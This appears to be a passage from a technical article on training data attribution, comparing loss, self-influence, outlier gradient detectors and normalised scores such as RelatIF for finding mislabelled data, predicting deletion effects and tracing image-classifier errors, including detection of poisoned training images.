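Sorting by loss takes much less computation, because it needs neither gradients nor a curvature matrix. In a two-class logistic regression, the self-influence of example $i$ is

$$I(i,i) = (p_i - y_i)^2 \; x_i^T H^{-1} x_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1 and $y_i$ is the label, 0 or 1. The loss depends only on the size of $p_i - y_i$ and grows with it. If $x_i^T H^{-1} x_i$ were the same for every example, sorting by loss and sorting by self-influence would give the same order. Self-influence therefore adds only this input term, which is large for unusual inputs.

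Whether the term helps depends on where the errors are. In the seven-point regression, we can compare the faulty point with the highest-scoring correct point, first with the error of 7 at $x = 0$ and then with the same error at $x = 3$:

| Position of the error | Faulty point's loss, as a multiple of the highest correct point's | Faulty point's self-influence, as a multiple of the highest correct point's |
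|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 36 | 11 |
| $x = 3$ | 2.3 | 3.7 |

When the faulty point is at $x = 3$, it pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its residual to 3.75 and gives the correct point at $x = 2$ a residual of −2.5. The two losses are fairly close, but self-influence separates the points better because the faulty one has more leverage. When the faulty point is at $x = 0$, its leverage is lowest, and the input term mainly raises the scores of the correct points at the two ends.

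This may explain why self-influence beat loss on the spam emails. An email full of rare words has high leverage, so the model can partly fit a wrong label on it and keep its loss down. But leverage also moves correctly labelled emails with rare words up the ranking, and the person checking has to spend time on each of them.

Neither ranking is reliable once a network has memorised the wrong labels in its training data, because both depend on the error that remains at the end of training.

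### Outlier gradient analysis

*Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the curvature matrix and looks for unusual gradients. It assumes that most training examples help the model, so the harmful ones should be a minority whose gradients are unlike the others.

The experiments used three detectors, mostly on gradients from the last layer. Two flag the longest gradients, one using the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) and the other the L2 norm (Euclidean length). The third, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the gradients at random and flags those that are isolated after only a few splits.

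The squared L2 norm of an example's gradient is $g_i^T g_i$, the dot product of that gradient with itself. The L2 detector therefore ranks examples by self-influence computed without a curvature matrix.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the detectors on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two image datasets with labels from crowdworkers, so the errors are real human mistakes. CIFAR-10N comes in three versions, with 9%, 17% or 40% of the labels wrong. The researchers removed the 5% of images that a detector found most unusual, retrained a 34-layer network and measured its accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The averages over five runs, in percent, were:

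| Method | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Self-confidence | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| Self-influence | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
| L1 norm | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| L2 norm | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

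Self-confidence is probably the probability that the model gives to an example's own label, in which case it ranks examples exactly as the loss does. Self-influence beat self-confidence only on the dataset with the fewest wrong labels and was 0.5 to 1.0 points worse on the other three. The L2 norm beat self-influence on three datasets and was almost level on the fourth, so the curvature matrix brought no clear benefit in this experiment.

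Each of the three new detectors beat self-confidence on three of the four datasets, but three of these nine leads were less than 0.2 points. The best detector varied by dataset, so a user could not have known in advance which to choose.

Accuracy after retraining is only an indirect measure of detection. When 40% of the labels are wrong, removing 5% of the images still leaves about 37% of the remaining labels wrong, even if every removed image was mislabelled.

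Chhabra and colleagues measured detection directly on a small artificial dataset of 250 points, 20 of them mislabelled. The L1 and L2 detectors correctly classified 98% of the points as mislabelled or not, the isolation forest 96%, and self-influence and self-confidence 82% each. If these figures cover all 250 points, a method that flagged nothing would have scored 92%. A method that flagged 25 points would have scored 82% if it missed all 20 errors and 98% if it caught them all.

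However, better detection did not produce a better classifier. Removing the points flagged by the isolation forest raised test accuracy from 90% to 96%, while removing those flagged by either norm lowered it to 87%. The test set had only 100 points, so that drop is three more errors and could easily be chance.

They also flipped 20% of the training labels in four tasks, then fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the 70% of examples that each method ranked as most useful. The isolation forest gave the best results on three tasks and matched self-influence on the fourth, with much less computation.

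An example with an unusual gradient isn't necessarily harmful, even if most harmful examples have unusual gradients. It may be the only correct example of something rare, in which case deleting it would make the model worse on similar inputs. This is a reason to have a person check flagged examples before deleting them, as in Koh and Liang's simulation. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less useful on clean data and that choosing how many examples to flag is difficult.

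The detectors also produce one ranking for the whole training set, so they cannot explain a particular prediction. To match test prompts with similar training prompts, Chhabra and colleagues had to train a separate isolation forest for each of ten prompt categories. This worked perfectly on all three datasets, but it required knowing the categories beforehand.

### Can a normalised score still find outliers?

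Ell-RelatIF can, if we apply it to each training example as its own test example:

$$\frac{I(i,i)}{\sqrt{I(i,i)}} = \sqrt{I(i,i)}$$

Taking the square root does not change the order, so the result is the self-influence ranking.

A full cosine divides by the square root of the test example's self-influence as well:

$$\frac{I(i,i)}{\sqrt{I(i,i)} \, \sqrt{I(i,i)}} = 1$$

Every example gets a score of 1, so the cosine can't be used to tell them apart. The extra division is harmless when ranking for a single test example, but here the divisor changes from one example to the next and cancels the differences between them. GAS has the same problem because it adds up cosines, so every example would get the same total.

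A system that stores only unit-length gradients therefore cannot search for wrong labels in this way. Storing each gradient's original length takes one extra number per example and keeps the search possible.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

The influence function, divided by the number of training examples, predicts how much the test loss will rise if we delete an example. Normalised scores don't predict this rise, so we have to multiply an ell-RelatIF score by $\sqrt{I(i,i)}$ to recover the influence.

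Koh and Liang showed why the part of the length that depends on the training example's error matters. When they removed this factor from the influence function for a logistic regression on handwritten 1s and 7s, many images that should have scored close to zero got high scores. The model already fitted these images well, so deleting them would have changed little. In a two-class model, RelatIF also cancels the size of this error, so it can rank the same kind of image highly.

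The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions for many deletions at once. We draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, often half the data each, and train a model on each subset. For a test example, let $f(S_j)$ be the output of the model trained on $S_j$, and let $\tau_i$ be the score of training example $i$, with its sign chosen so that a higher score predicts a higher output. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores, and the LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs:

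$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation over } j \text{ of } \Big( \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i, \; f(S_j) \Big)$$

The LDS is the average rank correlation over many test examples. Rank correlation ignores scale, so dividing every score by the length of the test gradient doesn't change the LDS, but dividing each training example's score by a different number can change it a great deal.

Suppose one of ten training examples would raise the output by 10 and the other nine by 1 each, but all ten have the same cosine with the test example. A subset of five that includes the strong example would raise the output by 14, and a subset of five without it would raise it by 5. The cosines have the same sum for both subsets, so they cannot predict which one gives the higher output.

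Long gradients matter a lot in the LDS test. When we draw random halves of the data, the variance of the predicted output is about a quarter of the sum of the squared scores, as long as the scores average close to zero. An example whose score is 99 times as large as another's therefore contributes almost 10,000 times as much to the variance. Normalising high scores discards most of the information if they are accurate, as they mostly are in linear regression with plenty of data, but it could improve the LDS if they are exaggerated, by reducing the error they add to the predictions.

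Zhu and Cangelosi measured the LDS of influence functions without normalisation, using 100 random halves of the data and 2,000 test images. The LDS was 0.50 on MNIST, 0.47 on pictures of clothing, 0.46 on flowers and 0.43 on food, so the unnormalised scores predict a moderate part of the differences between subsets. These figures don't show whether dividing by length would raise or lower the LDS for the same networks.

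Tests that remove the highest-ranked examples give mixed results. Normalisation helped on the borderline images that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested, but unnormalised scores were better at identifying important examples among the sentence pairs that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested.

An experiment by Tailor and colleagues suggests that the residual may matter more than the division. They took test examples that a network classified correctly, removed the highest-ranked training examples with the same label, retrained the network, and counted how many of those test examples it then misclassified. They compared standard methods with two scores of their own. "Information loss" is the increase in uncertainty about a prediction when a set of training examples is missing, and "information gain" is the reduction in uncertainty from training on that set alone. Neither score uses the training labels, so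 neither depends on the residuals.

Removing the examples chosen by the new scores caused the most errors on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR10, although TRAK was close behind on CIFAR10. On a language task, the influence function with an EK-FAC curvature matrix tended to do best when the researchers removed few examples.

Tailor and colleagues also tried a simpler form of information gain that drops the denominator, so it does not adjust for the length of the training example's vector. It matched or slightly outperformed the form with the denominator on the clothing images, but did worse on the language task. For images at least, the advantage over influence functions probably comes from ignoring the residual, or from choosing examples that do not duplicate one another, rather than from dividing by length. They did not include RelatIF in the comparison.

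### Tracing a bad prediction to its cause

In the seven-point regression, the faulty label at $x = 0$ causes all of the error on the test point $(3, 3)$. The faulty point ranks first by the magnitude of the influence function but fourth under ell-RelatIF, behind three correct points that do not contribute to the error. It is still last when the points are sorted from most helpful to most harmful, so someone tracing an error should read the harmful end of the list as well as the top.

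Koh and Liang's hospital model, which made wrong predictions for many children, is a more realistic case. They had created the problem themselves by removing 20 children who had not been readmitted from the training data, which left only four children, three of them readmitted. The cause was not obvious from the model's parameters, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marks a patient as a child. Influence scores made it clearer. For one child with a wrong prediction, the three readmitted children had strongly harmful scores and the fourth child had a strongly helpful one.

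Normalisation would not hide these four patients in a much simpler model whose only inputs are a constant and the child marker. That model's prediction for children depends only on the children in the training data. Under ell-RelatIF's inner product, each training child has a cosine of 1 or −1 with a test child, and every other patient has a cosine of 0, so the four children stay at the top. The plain gradient cosine separates them less clearly, because the other patients have cosines of 0.71 in magnitude. With 127 features, the difference could almost disappear.

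Even ell-RelatIF discards the size of the unnormalised scores, which shows that the model's predictions for children depend on very few patients. This is what a hospital would most need to know. If the training data had contained 4,000 children instead of four, with the same share readmitted, the cosines in the simple model would be the same, but each child's unnormalised influence would be a thousandth as large.

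The size of an effect also matters for security, because someone checking whether a model is vulnerable to altered training data needs to know which examples can move it furthest, and a cosine does not measure that. Koh and Liang trained the last layer of an image classifier on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, then altered training images in ways too small to see. When they attacked each correctly classified test image separately, altering one training image reversed the prediction for 57% of them. In another attack, a single altered training image reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image. Koh and Liang note that ambiguous and mislabelled images are good targets for such attacks because their high loss makes them influential.

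But atypical examples that cause a bad prediction do not always have high influence scores. Tailor and colleagues added a small black-and-white pattern to 1% of the CIFAR10 training images and changed their labels. The trained network misclassified almost every test image with the pattern. For each of 100 such test images, 50 of the altered training images were the known cause. The table shows the share of these 50 that appeared in the top 50 results, and the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first one found).

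| Ranking | Share found in top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Cosine of internal representations | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information gain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Information gain without denominator | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The influence function found only about three of the 50 images, probably because the network had learned the pattern so well that the images' gradients were small, as happened with Hammoudeh and Lowd's handwritten zeros. Still, a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 is what we would get if the first altered image always came second. Someone reading the top few results would often see the pattern, which might be enough to suspect an attack but not to remove it. Dropping the denominator from information gain again made no difference.

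### Reading both rankings

A user can rank training examples by both the influence function and ell-RelatIF. Once the denominators $\sqrt{I(i,i)}$ are stored, the ell-RelatIF ranking takes almost no extra computation. Sorting the training set by these denominators also gives an order for checking labels.

The two rankings are most useful where they disagree. An example that ranks high only on the influence function changes the model a lot but is not especially related to the prediction, so it is worth checking for a wrong label or an unusual input. An example that ranks high only on ell-RelatIF is closely related to the prediction, but deleting it may change very little. An example near the top of both rankings is the best candidate for a cause specific to this prediction. However, a group of examples can be the cause without ranking high on the influence function, as happened with the well-learned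 poisoned images.

Reading both the normalised and unnormalised rankings takes longer than reading one, and makes it easier for users to pick examples that support a theory they already hold. A product that shows the public a few examples for each prediction may reasonably use only the normalised ranking. An engineer who is about to delete data should start with the unnormalised scores and, if possible, retrain without the chosen examples to check the effect.

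A single default would be hard to justify, even among scores that ignore the residual. Tailor and colleagues found that information loss, which had detected every altered image, was much worse than information gain at choosing a small set of CIFAR10 images to train on. With 500 images, information gain led to an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 30.8% for a random choice, 23.2% for the influence function and 15.7% for TRAK. Much of the shortfall of the last two came from choosing too many images from some classes. Requiring equal numbers from each class helped them considerably, but they still did worse than information gain.
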